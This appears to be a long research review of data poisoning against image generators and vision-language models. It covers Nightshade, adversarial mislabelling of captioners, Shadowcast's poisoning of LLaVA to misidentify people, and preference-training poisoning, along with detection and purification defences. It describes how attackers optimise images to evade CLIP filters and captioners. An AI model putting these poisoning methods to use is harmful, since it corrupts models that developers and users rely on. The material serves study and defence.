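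Training at heavy noise recovered a good part of the loss caused by AdvDM but almost nothing of the loss caused by the encoder attack. Styborski and colleagues attribute AdvDM's weakness to how it searches for perturbations. At heavy noise, the latent is almost all noise, so the denoiser can predict the noise well whatever the picture shows, and AdvDM finds little error to increase. Its perturbations therefore act mostly at lighter noise, which training at heavy noise avoids.

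An encoder attack changes the latent without using the denoiser. Heavy noise hides fine detail in a latent but leaves some of its broad layout, so the failure of this defence suggests that the encoder attack had changed the layout too. The latents' frequencies are also consistent with this. Compared with clean latents, AdvDM's contained more fine detail and the encoder attack's contained less, as one would expect if AdvDM adds a texture while the encoder attack replaces some of the picture's content. Neither measurement shows what the new content is.

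The maps fit either explanation for the encoder attack. The attack's target was Mist's high-contrast picture, which repeats a logo across the whole frame. If training had tied the word to the logo, as we would expect if the causal argument is right, the word's map would also spread across the whole picture. Styborski and colleagues measured how much the generated pictures resembled the lost object, but not how much they resembled the target, which would have helped to distinguish a learned logo from a learned texture.

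Other results on personalisation also suggest that the target's content matters. When Liang and Wu changed the target of Mist's encoder attack, the protection against DreamBooth varied greatly. If the texture depended only on the attack method, it should have worked about equally well for every target. However, the protection may also have varied because some targets allow larger changes to the latent than others.

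Textual inversion differs from Nightshade in ways that make a shared texture easier to learn. Its training set is a handful of pictures, all perturbed, and the word being learned has no earlier meaning. Nightshade pictures compete with clean pictures of dogs, and each Nightshade picture has a different anchor, which should make their perturbations less alike.

The strongest evidence against the texture explanation is what poisoned models draw. A model that had learned to associate a texture with "dog" should produce dogs with that texture, or incoherent images. Shan and colleagues instead show recognisable pictures of the destination concept, and a later test by Ding and colleagues found that most pictures for a poisoned concept were of good quality but showed the wrong thing. If a model draws a cat when prompted for a dog, something in the training data must have specified the cat. In a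 clean-label attack on a latent model, the shifted latents are the only obvious source of that information.

The two explanations could both be partly right. The cat-like content may determine what the model draws, while a shared trace may help the model tell poisoned latents from clean ones and so strengthen the link with "dog". That could account for some of Nightshade's advantage over wrong captions, which closeness alone does not explain.

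### An experiment that would separate them

The ratio r can't decide between these explanations because it combines two kinds of movement. Let d = F(xᵃ) − F(x) be the step from the dog's latent to the anchor's. The shift that the perturbation actually causes can be written as

F(x + δ) − F(x) = a·d + u

where a is the fraction of the way that the latent has travelled towards the anchor, and u is the rest of the movement, at right angles to d. It follows that

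r² = (1 − a)² + ‖u‖² / ‖d‖²

Suppose the dog and the anchor are 100 apart and r = 0.4. The latent may have moved 60% of the way straight toward the anchor (a = 0.6, u = 0), or it may have moved the full distance but ended up 40 to one side (a = 1, ‖u‖ = 40). The damage comes from a·d according to the causal argument, and from whatever the u of different pictures have in common according to the texture explanation.

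An experimenter can test the parts separately by giving the denoiser latents directly, as Yang and colleagues did. Starting from one set of Nightshade pictures, the experimenter would make four training sets with identical captions and the same clean data:

| Latent paired with the "dog" caption | What it tests |
|---|---|
| F(x) + a·d + u | The complete poison |
| F(x) + a·d | Movement towards the cat alone |
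| F(x) + u | The leftover pattern alone |
| F(xᵃ) | The undisguised anchor |

For each trained model, the experimenter should count how often the prompt "dog" produces a cat and, separately, how often it produces anything other than a dog. If closeness causes the damage, the movement towards the cat should by itself produce nearly as many cats as the complete poison, and a model trained with only the leftover pattern should still mostly produce dogs. If the damage comes from the model learning a shared texture, the leftover pattern should cause most of it. If the complete poison causes much more damage than either part alone, the damage depends on both. Comparing the complete poison with the undisguised anchor would also isolate the effect of the disguise.

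Two more checks would make the results easier to interpret. F(x) + a·d is a blend of two latents, and blending alone might affect the model, so one more training set should blend each dog with another dog by the same amount. The leftover pattern could also contain parts of a cat other than the anchor. Decoding F(x) + u before training would show whether it does.

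## How the same image looks to other encoders, captioners and filters

A Nightshade picture of a dog has features close to a cat's only under the encoder that the attacker used. The developer who downloads it may run it through a filter that compares the picture with its caption, a captioner that writes a new description, and a generator whose encoder differs from the attacker's. In any of these networks, the picture's features may be those of an ordinary dog.

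### Poison made with another generator

An attacker does best with a copy of the victim's own generator. Shan and colleagues also tested what happens without one, by making 200 poisoned pictures with one model and training a different model on them. These are the attack success rates, as judged by a CLIP classifier:

| Attacker's model | Victim: small model trained from scratch | Victim: Stable Diffusion 2 | Victim: Stable Diffusion XL | Victim: DeepFloyd |
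|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

When the attacker had the victim's own model, the four results averaged 91%, including the highest figure, 96%. When the attacker used a different model, the twelve results ranged from 72% to 90% and averaged 83%, about 8 percentage points lower. Poison made with Stable Diffusion XL transferred best, which the team attributes to a better model extracting more general features.

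If poison works through closeness in latent space, it should transfer best between models with similar encoders. Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL have encoders of the same design, though XL's was trained from scratch. The small model follows the recipe of Rombach and colleagues, so its encoder is probably related to both. DeepFloyd has no encoder. Yet poison made with Stable Diffusion 2 succeeded 86% of the time on DeepFloyd and only 78% on Stable Diffusion XL. Poison made with the small model also succeeded more often on DeepFloyd than on either Stable Diffusion model.

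The table fits a simpler pattern, in which some models make stronger poison and some are easier to poison, whether or not their encoders are alike. The conflict seen with DeepFloyd now extends across a whole row and column. The causal argument may still hold for latent models, whose encoders may be similar enough for a perturbation to carry over, but the table isn't evidence for it.

Nightshade's laboratory later published *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025), in which Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, including Shan and Zhao, expect clean-label poison made for one model to have little effect on others. They reason that the attacker has to know the feature space of the model being trained. This follows from the theory, but it doesn't fit the 83%.

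Two encoders can also agree on ordinary photographs but disagree on perturbed ones, as Stable Diffusion's original encoder and the version hardened by Lee and colleagues do. The hardening took only 5,000 training steps on 100,000 pictures. Similar behaviour on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer from one encoder to another. Computing the ratio r under the victim's encoder for pictures made with the attacker's encoder would test this directly, but nobody seems to have published that measurement.

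### Filters that compare picture and caption

Dataset builders often use alignment filtering to discard pairs whose picture and caption don't match. A program compares CLIP's output for the picture with its output for the caption and drops the pair if the two are too dissimilar. This works well against plainly false captions.

Shan and colleagues tested the filter on 300 poisoned pairs for each concept and set the threshold so that it also discarded 10% of clean LAION pairs. Recall is the share of poisoned pairs that the filter discards, and precision is the share of discarded pairs that are poisoned.

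| Poison | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong captions | 91% | 89% |
| Nightshade | 63% | 47% |

Removing everything that the filter flagged reduced Nightshade's success by less than 4 percentage points.

CLIP places a cat picture far from the caption "dog", so the filter catches the mismatch. The Nightshade perturbation moves a dog photograph towards a cat in the generator's latent space but much less in CLIP's, so the photograph still fits its caption there. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the two networks being trained on different tasks.

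CLIP does detect some of the change, though. The CLIP filter caught 47% of the poison, compared with the 10% that discarding pairs at random would catch, even though Nightshade's captions fit the word "dog" unusually well.

The filter fails partly because Nightshade needs so few poisoned images. Catching 47% of 300 leaves 159, and the original tests reached 70–80% success with 50. An attack that needs more poisoned images might fail after the same filtering.

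Precision would be far lower in practice, because it depends on how much of the data is poison. If 300 Nightshade pairs were hidden among 100,000 clean ones, the filter would discard 141 of them along with 10,000 clean pairs, for a precision of 1.4%. For wrong captions, precision would still be only 2.6%. A developer using the filter would lose a tenth of the clean data and could not assume that a discarded pair was probably poison.

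### New captions for old pictures

Developers now replace captions more often than they check them. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024 and found usable documentation for ten. Every documented model from DALL-E 3 (2023) onward was trained on captions written by a vision-language model, a network that produces text from an image. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, and the other developers used public ones, which an attacker can download and study.

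Recaptioning defeats the simplest form of poisoning, in which an attacker posts a cat picture with the caption "dog". The captioner labels the picture "cat", and the pair becomes accurate. Recaptioning doesn't stop Nightshade, because its captions are already accurate. The captioner labels a perturbed dog photograph "dog", the encoder still produces the shifted latent, and the denoiser trains on the same mismatch between caption and latent.

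In their 2023 work, Shan and colleagues used BLIP, a captioner from Salesforce, to replace the caption of every picture in the poisoned dataset, then trained models on the result. BLIP's captions often still named the poisoned concept or something related to it, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points for both the small model and Stable Diffusion XL. Many captioners have image encoders similar to CLIP's, so a perturbation that changes CLIP's output only a little is unlikely to make them caption the image wrongly.

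BLIP labels Nightshade pictures correctly because Nightshade's perturbation is aimed at a different network. BLIP can still be fooled by changes aimed at it. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) made it produce a chosen caption in 94–96% of cases by changing 7 of the 577 patches it divides a picture into. The same changes worked on pictures that weren't used to compute them.

Modern captions could still weaken Nightshade in another way. Long machine-written captions, like those for *Lens*, describe the breed, the lawn and the light as well as the dog. A developer who uses them undoes the attacker's selection of captions that focus on one concept. The attacker would then probably need more poison, but this is a prediction that the BLIP experiment doesn't test, since BLIP usually writes a single short sentence.

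### Pictures aimed at the captioner

An attacker can also turn the captioner into the source of the false label. To make a generator draw cats for "dog", the attacker takes a cat photograph and perturbs it until the captioner's image encoder places it near a dog. The captioner then writes a caption about a dog, and the denoiser receives a latent that really does represent a cat. Wu and colleagues call this adversarial mislabelling. With a captioner in the pipeline, the three methods compare as follows:

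| Method | What people see | Caption after rewriting | What the latent represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong caption | Cat | "Cat" | Cat |
| Nightshade | Dog | "Dog" | Something closer to a cat |
| Adversarial mislabelling | Cat | "Dog" | Cat |

Definitions of clean-label poisoning disagree about this case. The attacker alters only the images, not the labels, which satisfies NIST's definition. But anyone who looked at the resulting image and caption would see a cat with a caption about a dog, so the label is dirty if judged by appearance.

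Wu and colleagues tested three public captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, on pictures whose pixel values had been changed by at most 16 out of 255. They counted a success only if the caption named the attacker's concept, left out the real one and, according to CLIP, matched the attacker's target picture better than the original. On average, 72% of perturbed LAION pictures and 91% of perturbed pictures from a collection of detailed photographs met this standard. The team suggests that plain backgrounds, which are common in the LAION pictures, make a perturbation harder to hide.

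They then fine-tuned three generators on 12,500 pairs. A quarter of the pairs were poison, with 125 pictures for each of 25 concepts, all successfully mislabelled. For comparison, they used the same pictures without perturbations and attached false captions by hand. The figures are the share of generated pictures that did not show the requested concept. For a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1, that share is about 9%.

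| Generator | Mislabelled by the captioner | Mislabelled by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

These results extend the evidence on poisoning from older U-Net generators to FLUX, a 2024 model with a transformer denoiser, which also learned false associations from a modest number of pairs. Every poisoned latent in this test came from a picture that visibly showed the wrong thing, so the results don't show that closeness in FLUX's latent space can create such pairs. Fewer poisoned pictures also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where 25 per concept produced a 58% failure rate and 50 produced 82%.

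The comparison between the columns bears on why Nightshade needs only about a tenth as many pictures as an attack using ordinary wrong captions, which is still an open question. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the perturbed pictures did better than the unperturbed ones in all six combinations of dataset and captioner, by an average of about 6 points. These perturbations targeted the captioner, so there is no reason to expect them to move the generator's latent towards anything useful. Wu and colleagues suggest that perturbed pictures produce larger training errors, which they did measure, and so larger changes to the weights. If that is right, some of a poison's strength could come from being perturbed at all. But the advantage was only 1 point on Stable Diffusion XL and reversed on FLUX, and the hand-made captions may have differed in other ways. The advantage is also much too small to explain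 a tenfold reduction in the number of pictures needed.

An alignment filter set to discard 5% of clean pairs removed every poisoned pair, because CLIP still recognised the cat and the caption didn't match it. When the attacker also adjusted the pictures to match the false caption under CLIP, the filter removed only 6% of the poisoned pairs. Because the filter relies on an encoder, an attacker who knows which one a developer uses can optimise the pictures against it too.

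Using several captioners gives only limited protection. Nvidia's SANA project captions each picture with several models and favours captions with high CLIP scores. Wu and colleagues tested a similar setup with three captioners against a version of the attack adjusted for CLIP. Always choosing the highest-scoring caption selected the false one 99% of the time, because the attacker had already made it score well. Choosing more randomly cut this to 38%, but the poisoned generator still failed on 60% of prompts.

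In the basic attack, perturbations computed for one captioner fooled an unfamiliar one less than 1% of the time. Targeting eight CLIP-style encoders at once raised the rate to 73% for LLaVA and 81% for BLIP-3, but only 19% for CogVLM, whose image encoder differs more from the eight. This version also fooled commercial captioners from Microsoft (42%) and Google (45%). These rates are for mislabelled pictures rather than poisoned models, so they aren't directly comparable with Nightshade's 72–90%. Still, they make it more surprising that Nightshade transfers so well when its program targets only one model.

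The same weakness affects tasks other than captioning. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used subtle perturbations to make vision-language models answer confidently as if they had been shown a different picture. They note that people now rely on these models to check facts, compare products and moderate content.

### Poisoning a vision-language model

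Adversarial mislabelling leaves the captioner unchanged. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead poisons the data developers use to fine-tune a vision-language model, so that the model later misdescribes unaltered photographs.

The set-up closely resembles the one in Poison Frogs. Developers usually freeze the model's image encoder and train the language part on pictures with matching text. In one test, Xu and colleagues wanted the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. They perturbed photographs of Biden until the encoder placed them near photographs of Trump, then paired the altered photographs with accurate text about Biden. The language part learned to produce "Joe Biden" from features like Trump's, and then did so for real photographs of Trump.

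This reverses Nightshade's arrangement, in which the picture looks like the concept under attack but has the features of another. The arrangements differ because the two kinds of model work in opposite directions. A generator goes from words to latents, so the attacker has to attach the wrong latent to the word "dog". To attack a vision-language model, which goes from features to words, the attacker has to attach the wrong words to the features of the person or object that the model is meant to misidentify.

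Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean pairs and limited the change to each pixel value to 8 out of 255. With 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the data, both attacks made the model misidentify images more than 60% of the time. With 50, the model identified Trump as Biden in over 95% of photographs and mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light over 80% of the time. Its scores on two standard benchmarks stayed close to those of a clean model, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the attack from general performance.

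They also trained the model to describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for physical health. The video-game result has to be compared with a model trained only on clean data, which already described video games that way for about half of the test pictures.

Poison made with two other vision-language models, which have different image encoders, still worked against LLaVA-1.5 but was generally weaker. Adding more poison usually strengthened the attack, except with the junk-food poison made with MiniGPT-v2. This is what one would expect if closeness in feature space matters and carries over only partly between encoders.

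Shadowcast is good evidence that proximity under a frozen encoder can let a few examples change what a model learns. It is weaker evidence about image generators, because its encoder groups pictures by meaning and the trained part produces text. A captioner poisoned this way could in principle also mislabel a generator's training pictures, including ones no attacker had touched, but Xu and colleagues did not test that.

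### Encoders in newer generators

Generators from 2025 and 2026 encode pictures in several ways. Some, such as *Lens* and MOSI.AI's model, share an encoder, so a perturbation computed for that encoder would have targeted both. Nobody seems to have tested Nightshade on these newer generators, so most of what follows is prediction.

Many recent autoencoders describe each cell of the latent grid with 16 numbers instead of 4. A 512×512 picture then has 65,536 latent numbers, one for every 12 pixel values instead of one for every 48. The toy encoder from earlier suggests that this makes a close match harder. With pixel changes of 8/255, an attacker who has to move 16 values per block can move each by about 0.085, compared with 0.16 for four values. The total distance across the latent is almost the same, 22 compared with 21. But if each number varies as much as before, the gap between two unrelated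 pictures doubles, from 100 to 200 in the earlier example, so the perturbation can close only about a ninth of the gap instead of a fifth.

Under the same visibility limit, the altered image should therefore end up farther from the cat in feature space. This prediction could fail if the extra channels mainly store fine texture, which small pixel changes can easily alter, although changing those channels might add little of the cat's content.

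The nearest test comes from *The Alignment Illusion*, which attacks preference training on models including Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose encoder has 16 channels. The attacker targets the CLIP or BLIP encoder of the reward model if developers train one separately, or the generator's own encoder if they train the generator directly on preferences. With 2% of the data poisoned and pixel changes of 8 out of 255, a CLIP-based reward model preferred pictures with strawberries for "fruit" prompts 100% of the time, up from 56%. The paper describes the two routes as about equally effective, with success rates of up to 96.88%. But some of its experiments let the attacker set the preference labels, so the highest rate may not come from the clean-label version.

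The same paper also gives a reason to expect older poisons to work less well. After Stable Diffusion 3.5 was poisoned to draw Donald Trump for prompts about a joker, further training on clean preference data gradually weakened the effect. In the paper's survey, every generator with a public technical report since August 2025 had gone through some kind of preference training. This is one example with one concept, but Nightshade's durability tests covered only further training on ordinary captioned pictures, not preference training.

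Encoders built on pretrained vision models such as DINOv2 may be easier to exploit, because they probably resemble the late classifier layers where Sabour and colleagues got their closest matches. A perturbation aimed at such an encoder could plausibly give a dog photograph the general features of a cat rather than just part of one cat picture. The attack might also be easier to detect if filters and captioners use similar encoders and respond to the same perturbation.

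In the extreme case, the generator and the captioner would share one encoder. A dog photograph with cat features would then get the caption "cat" and a cat-like latent, so the pair would not teach the generator a false association. Nightshade depends on the two networks encoding the image differently, so a shared encoder should largely defeat it, but only when developers replace the original captions. This prediction would be easy to test.

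Some developers tune the encoder together with the denoiser. If they then freeze and publish it, an attacker can target it like any other. If they keep tuning it on poisoned data, training might undo the shift, as it did in Shafahi and colleagues' AlexNet test. An encoder that is still changing is also harder to target because the attacker can't compute in advance where it will place a picture in feature space.

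The mechanism predicts almost no effect on pixel-space models, but Nightshade's results on DeepFloyd contradict that prediction. Training a newer pixel-space generator on Nightshade images would show whether DeepFloyd is an exception.

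## Detecting and removing the perturbation

A Nightshade picture has to look almost unchanged to people while its latent shifts a lot. Both requirements help a defender. The visible content doesn't match the latent, so CLIP-based filters catch some of the poison and decoding a latent can reveal a disguise. The perturbation is also a small pattern that one program computes in one way, so a developer can look for it, or try to erase it, before training starts. The perturbation is fixed once an artist posts the picture, but a company can run whatever tools exist years later on its stored copy.

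### Pairs that stand out in training

A denoiser trained on clean data has learned to associate the caption "dog" with dog-like latents, so a cat-like latent with that caption should produce a large error. Shan and colleagues tested a filter that discards the pairs with the highest training loss. Its precision was 73%. Its recall was 47%, the same as the CLIP filter's, so more than half of the poison stayed in the data.

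The filter does poorly because many clean pairs from the web are as hard to predict as poisoned ones. Some captions have little to do with the picture, and other pairs show unusual objects or cluttered scenes. Discarding every pair with a high loss also removes rare pictures that the model could have learned from.

A sharper test would compare two losses for the same picture, using the same noise:

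Δ = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, "dog") − ε‖² − E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, "cat") − ε‖²

Whatever makes a picture hard to predict under any caption affects both terms and largely cancels. The loss filter uses only the first term, so it lacks this cancellation. A clearly positive Δ means that "cat" fits the latent better than "dog" does. The defender would have to guess the destination concept or try many of them, which multiplies the computation, and the test would fail if the latent had moved only part of the way.

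The team also looked for pairs with outlier gradients, which would push the model's weights in an unusual direction. With the threshold set to discard 10% of clean pairs, this test found less than 32% of the poisoned pairs, about three times what discarding pairs at random would find. In an update with 100 poisoned pairs and 100,000 clean ones, the developer would discard 10,000 clean pairs to remove at most 32 poisoned ones. This weak result isn't surprising if Nightshade's strength comes from the consistency of its pictures, because each poisoned pair could then have a fairly ordinary gradient. Only the agreement among the pairs would be unusual, and a test that checks one pair at a time can't detect that.

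Counting words in the captions takes less computation. An attack on "dog" adds captions about dogs, so the word should become more common than usual. Shan and colleagues give no precision or recall for this method, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean pictures per concept. Such a count varies between random samples by about √2,260, or 48, so 50 poisoned pictures could not be distinguished from chance variation. But an update of 100,000 pairs would contain about 164 clean pictures per concept, with a chance variation of about 13, so 100 extra pictures would stand out clearly.

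The web changes between scrapes, though, and scrapes don't sample it at random. A popular film about dragons could raise the count for "dragon" by more than an attacker would. A suspicious count also doesn't identify which of the word's pictures to remove.

### A network trained on the tool's own output

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) looks for the perturbation itself rather than its effect on training. Nightshade is free to download, so anyone can use it to make as many pairs of clean and treated pictures as they like. Subtracting the clean picture from the treated one gives the exact perturbation. LightShed uses these examples to train an autoencoder that outputs an estimate, δ̂, of the perturbation in a given picture.

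LightShed depends on perturbations for different pictures having something in common. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that they look different from image to image, but "it's still the same process that is applied". The Glaze team, by contrast, had argued that the dimension Glaze alters changes with each artwork, so an attacker who doesn't know which one was altered will struggle to disrupt the effect. The team also keeps Glaze's code closed to make such attacks harder. LightShed gets around both obstacles by learning from Glaze's output.

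To decide whether a picture is poisoned, LightShed measures the entropy of the estimate, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes:

H(δ̂) = − Σ_v p_v log₂ p_v

Here p_v is the share of the estimated perturbation that has the value v. If the network detects no perturbation and outputs a blank array, a single value has a share of 1 and the entropy H is 0. An estimate with widely varied values has high entropy, and LightShed flags the picture when H exceeds a threshold.

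Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and no clean ones. Out of 300 poisoned pictures, a filter with that recall would miss 0.06 on average, compared with 159 for the loss filter. A test with no false alarms doesn't guarantee that there would be none in billions of pictures. If the test used 10,000 clean pictures (an invented number), the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. In a collection of 3 billion, the filter would then remove up to 900,000 good pictures, but a developer could do without them because they make up only 0.03% of the total.

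LightShed then removes the perturbation by subtracting the estimate. Using the earlier linear approximation, the cleaned picture's latent is

F(x + δ − δ̂) ≈ F(x) + J(δ − δ̂)

so only the error in the estimate still moves the latent. In the toy encoder, a perturbation of 8/255 moved a latent value by 0.43. Suppose the estimate has the right size everywhere but the wrong sign at one pixel value in ten. Subtracting it cancels the perturbation at the other nine and doubles it at the tenth, which leaves a fifth of the movement, about 0.09. The estimate therefore doesn't have to be perfect to undo most of the shift.

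Foerster and colleagues say that LightShed generalises across perturbation techniques, so that a single model can recognise poisoned images. That could mean recognising images from several tools after training on examples from each, or recognising images from a tool the model has never seen. Only the second ability would protect a developer on the day someone releases a new tool. The difference may not matter for long, because anyone with a copy of the new tool can make new training pairs.

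A test of removal was less favourable. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) applied LightShed to cat pictures protected with Mist, using the version its inventors had trained on Mist. They used textual inversion to learn a new word from each group of five cleaned pictures, then generated new cats with it. In over 85% of pairs, people preferred cats generated the same way from unprotected pictures, and the team concludes that LightShed fails to remove Mist effectively. (Murtuza Jadliwala worked on both LightShed and this paper.)

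The main part of the study had only 15 participants, and it found no significant difference between cats learned from unprotected pictures and cats learned from uncleaned Mist-protected pictures. Either the test was too small to measure Mist's effect, or LightShed's processing did more harm than Mist. The result has little bearing on detecting Nightshade, but it is a reason not to assume that good detection always comes with clean removal.

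### Erasing a perturbation without finding it

In purification, the developer processes every picture in a way that should keep what people see but destroy any fragile perturbation. This requires no examples of the tool's output. The simplest method is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that viewers barely notice. Resizing also works on fine detail, by blending neighbouring pixels. Both methods take little computation, and trainers resize pictures anyway.

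Random noise alone is not enough to drown out the perturbation, as the arithmetic from the toy encoder shows. Suppose the noise has a typical size of 32/255 on the same 0-to-1 scale, four times the largest change the attacker makes to any pixel. Most of the noise cancels when the encoder adds up a block of 192 values, so it moves the latent value by only about 0.13. The attacker's changes all push the latent value in the same direction and still move it by 0.43. The noise has to be followed by a step that replaces the noisy pixels with new ones, as a diffusion model's denoiser does. The denoiser has learned what natural pictures look like, so it tends to redraw the picture without the unnatural pattern.

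More noise erases more of the perturbation and more of the picture.

Xue and Chen compared several kinds of purification on pictures that protection tools had perturbed by up to 16/255. They edited each cleaned picture with a latent diffusion model and measured the FID between the edits and a clean dataset. Edits of unprotected pictures scored 166, and a lower score means that purification worked better:

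| Purification | AdvDM | PhotoGuard | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 297 | 375 | 372 |
| JPEG compression | 296 | 359 | 351 |
| Cropping and resizing | 210 | 295 | 289 |
| Noise, then a latent diffusion model | 300 | 385 | 380 |
| Noise, then a pixel-space model (GrIDPure) | 200 | 220 | 230 |

JPEG compression barely helped. This partly supports the Glaze team's advice to artists that screenshots, compression and added noise do not break its tool, although cropping and resizing worked better than that advice suggests. The latent diffusion model made matters slightly worse. It has to encode the picture before denoising it, so it starts from the latent that the attacker has already shifted. A pixel-space model avoids this problem because it has no encoder.

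Xue and Chen's own method, PDM-Pure, uses a stronger pixel-space model, DeepFloyd. It shrinks the picture to a 64×64 copy and a 256×256 copy, then adds noise to the larger one. DeepFloyd's second stage denoises that copy, guided by the smaller copy and a general prompt, and the third stage enlarges the result to 1024×1024. For pictures protected with AdvDM, the FID fell to 161, slightly better than for pictures that were never protected. Xue and Chen report that PDM-Pure worked best against every protection they compared. Working at 256×256 can lose detail in larger pictures, so they also describe a version that cleans a large picture patch by patch.

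The tests of PDM-Pure covered editing and imitation tools, including Glaze, but not Nightshade. PDM-Pure should also work on Nightshade, which moves latents in much the same way as PhotoGuard. However, it relies on DeepFloyd being unaffected by perturbations, and Shan and colleagues reported poisoning DeepFloyd with a 90% success rate. If training on perturbed dog photographs does stop DeepFloyd from drawing dogs, a purifier built on it might not remove whatever causes that.

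Noisy upscaling is another version of the same idea. The user adds random noise to a picture and gives it to Stable Diffusion's upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures. Upscaling alone leaves the perturbation in place, but the upscaler was trained on noisy pictures, so adding noise first makes it redraw the detail. Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr introduced the method in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) and found that it got past Glaze 1.1, Mist and a similar tool called Anti-DreamBooth. They then tried it on Glaze 2.0 with the work of one cartoonist and reported almost perfect imitation.

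By 2026, purification no longer needed a special method. Pleimling and colleagues gave protected pictures to general image-to-image models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". They tested six protection schemes, mostly watermarks or protections for faces, but not Nightshade. In the test closest to Nightshade, they had a model learn Van Gogh's style from Mist-protected paintings, then used CLIP to classify the style of the pictures it generated. Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three labels for 1.3% of pictures without purification, 48.2% after an earlier specialised method and 74.6% after purification with FLUX. Even with FLUX, Van Gogh was the top label for only 4.1%, so the recovery was far from complete.

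Xue and Chen had found that purifying images with a latent diffusion model was useless, yet FLUX is also a latent diffusion model. The results most likely differ because FLUX has its own encoder, while Mist computes its perturbations against Stable Diffusion's. If so, a poisoner who knows which model a developer uses for purification could target that model's encoder too.

Newer models also did better without special training. Against a tool that protects photographs of faces, purification with Stable Diffusion XL recovered the person's identity in 64% of cases. Fine-tuning it on pairs of protected and unprotected pictures raised the rate to 70%, but Stable Diffusion 3 reached 78% with only a prompt.

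A purified picture is partly a new one. After FLUX had processed the Van Gogh paintings, their SSIM with the originals was 0.43, compared with 0.81 for the protected versions. In the cat experiment, people judged the cats learned from photographs purified with OpenAI's GPT-4o more fitting than those learned from the original photographs in over 80% of pairs, so GPT-4o must have added something that the photographs didn't contain. MOSI.AI removed AI-made pictures from its training data, and a developer with the same policy might prefer to discard a suspicious picture rather than have another model redraw it.

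The hardened encoder from Lee and colleagues avoids this cost, since it leaves the pictures alone and changes how the generator encodes them.

### How the toolmakers answer

The Glaze team reproduced noisy upscaling and confirmed that it had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. Their main objection was that it damages the art by replacing many of the artist's pixels with model-generated ones, so removing more of Glaze also removes more of the style an imitator wants to learn. They saw the worst damage in faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures, and conceded that smooth, flat-coloured styles are more vulnerable. This may account for much of the disagreement about version 2.0, because Hönig and colleagues tested a cartoonist's work.

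This reply is less useful for Nightshade, because a developer who wants a generator to draw dogs can tolerate some lost texture as long as the latent represents a dog again, whereas someone imitating a painter needs the brushwork.

Zhao told Scientific American that digital security "is always a cat-and-mouse game". The team released Glaze 2.1 with short-term changes to resist noisy upscaling and promised a stronger update later. It announced that the next release, Glaze 2.2, adds support for new graphics cards. *GLEAN* (2024) describes a removal method trained on Glaze 2.1 and calls its results promising.

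The two sides differ mainly on whether an imperfect tool is worth having. As the Glaze team reads them, Hönig and colleagues think that weak protection is worse than none. The team compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes defeat them, and says that artists can treat their pictures again when an update comes out. Pleimling and colleagues point out that this comparison is weak because an artist has only one chance to protect a given file. Updating a virus scanner protects the computer it runs on, but a new version of Glaze does nothing for copies already downloaded.

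Later improvements in detection are a little less of a problem for Nightshade than for Glaze. Glaze has to keep working for as long as anyone might want to imitate the artist, while a Nightshade picture only has to go unnoticed until a developer trains on it. A better detector can't undo that training, but it can keep the picture out of the next model. Old poison therefore gets easier to catch, since a developer can scan stored pictures with the latest detector before each new run.

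Toolmakers could also design perturbations to resist detection and removal. Nightshade's program could add a penalty whenever a copy of LightShed detects the picture, just as an attacker can adjust a picture to pass a CLIP filter. Each added requirement leaves less freedom to move the latent, so the ratio r would probably rise. Pleimling and colleagues similarly included a purifier in the search for perturbations that protect faces. Of 17 pictures whose protection they had previously removed, only 17% withstood purification after this change. They think perturbations made of broad, low-frequency patterns are more promising.

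Another reply is that cleaning would be expensive, because developers would have to process billions of pictures to remove a few thousand poisoned ones. DailyAI quotes Nightshade's inventors as saying they want to raise the cost of unlicensed data rather than break models.

The strength of this argument depends on which defence a developer chooses. Suppose a diffusion-based purifier takes one second per picture on one GPU. Cleaning 3 billion pictures would take about 830,000 GPU hours, more than five times as many as it took to train the first Stable Diffusion. If a small detector can check 1,000 pictures a second, the same collection takes about 830 hours. Both speeds are invented, but a gap of this kind is realistic because a detector runs once per picture and a diffusion model runs many times. Developers who already use a language model to write a hundred-word description of every picture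 could add a detector with little extra computation.

Nightshade can still be useful when companies detect it. If they leave treated pictures out of training, it works as a "do not train" mark, and Shan told Keegan he would count that as a win. This argument is persuasive as long as companies discard the pictures they detect. LightShed's removal step would let them keep those pictures, but deleting them is simpler when they are a tiny part of a collection.

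The two goals conflict, however. If companies could detect and delete poisoned pictures accurately and cheaply, Nightshade would work better as an opt-out and protect the artists who use it. But companies could also keep scraping everything else at less cost, so they would have little reason to pay for licences.

### Use and effect outside the laboratory

Artists have taken up the tools. By June 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade a combined total of almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. *University of Chicago Magazine* reports almost seven million downloads for Glaze alone. If the two counts are from about the same time, Nightshade accounts for roughly two million.

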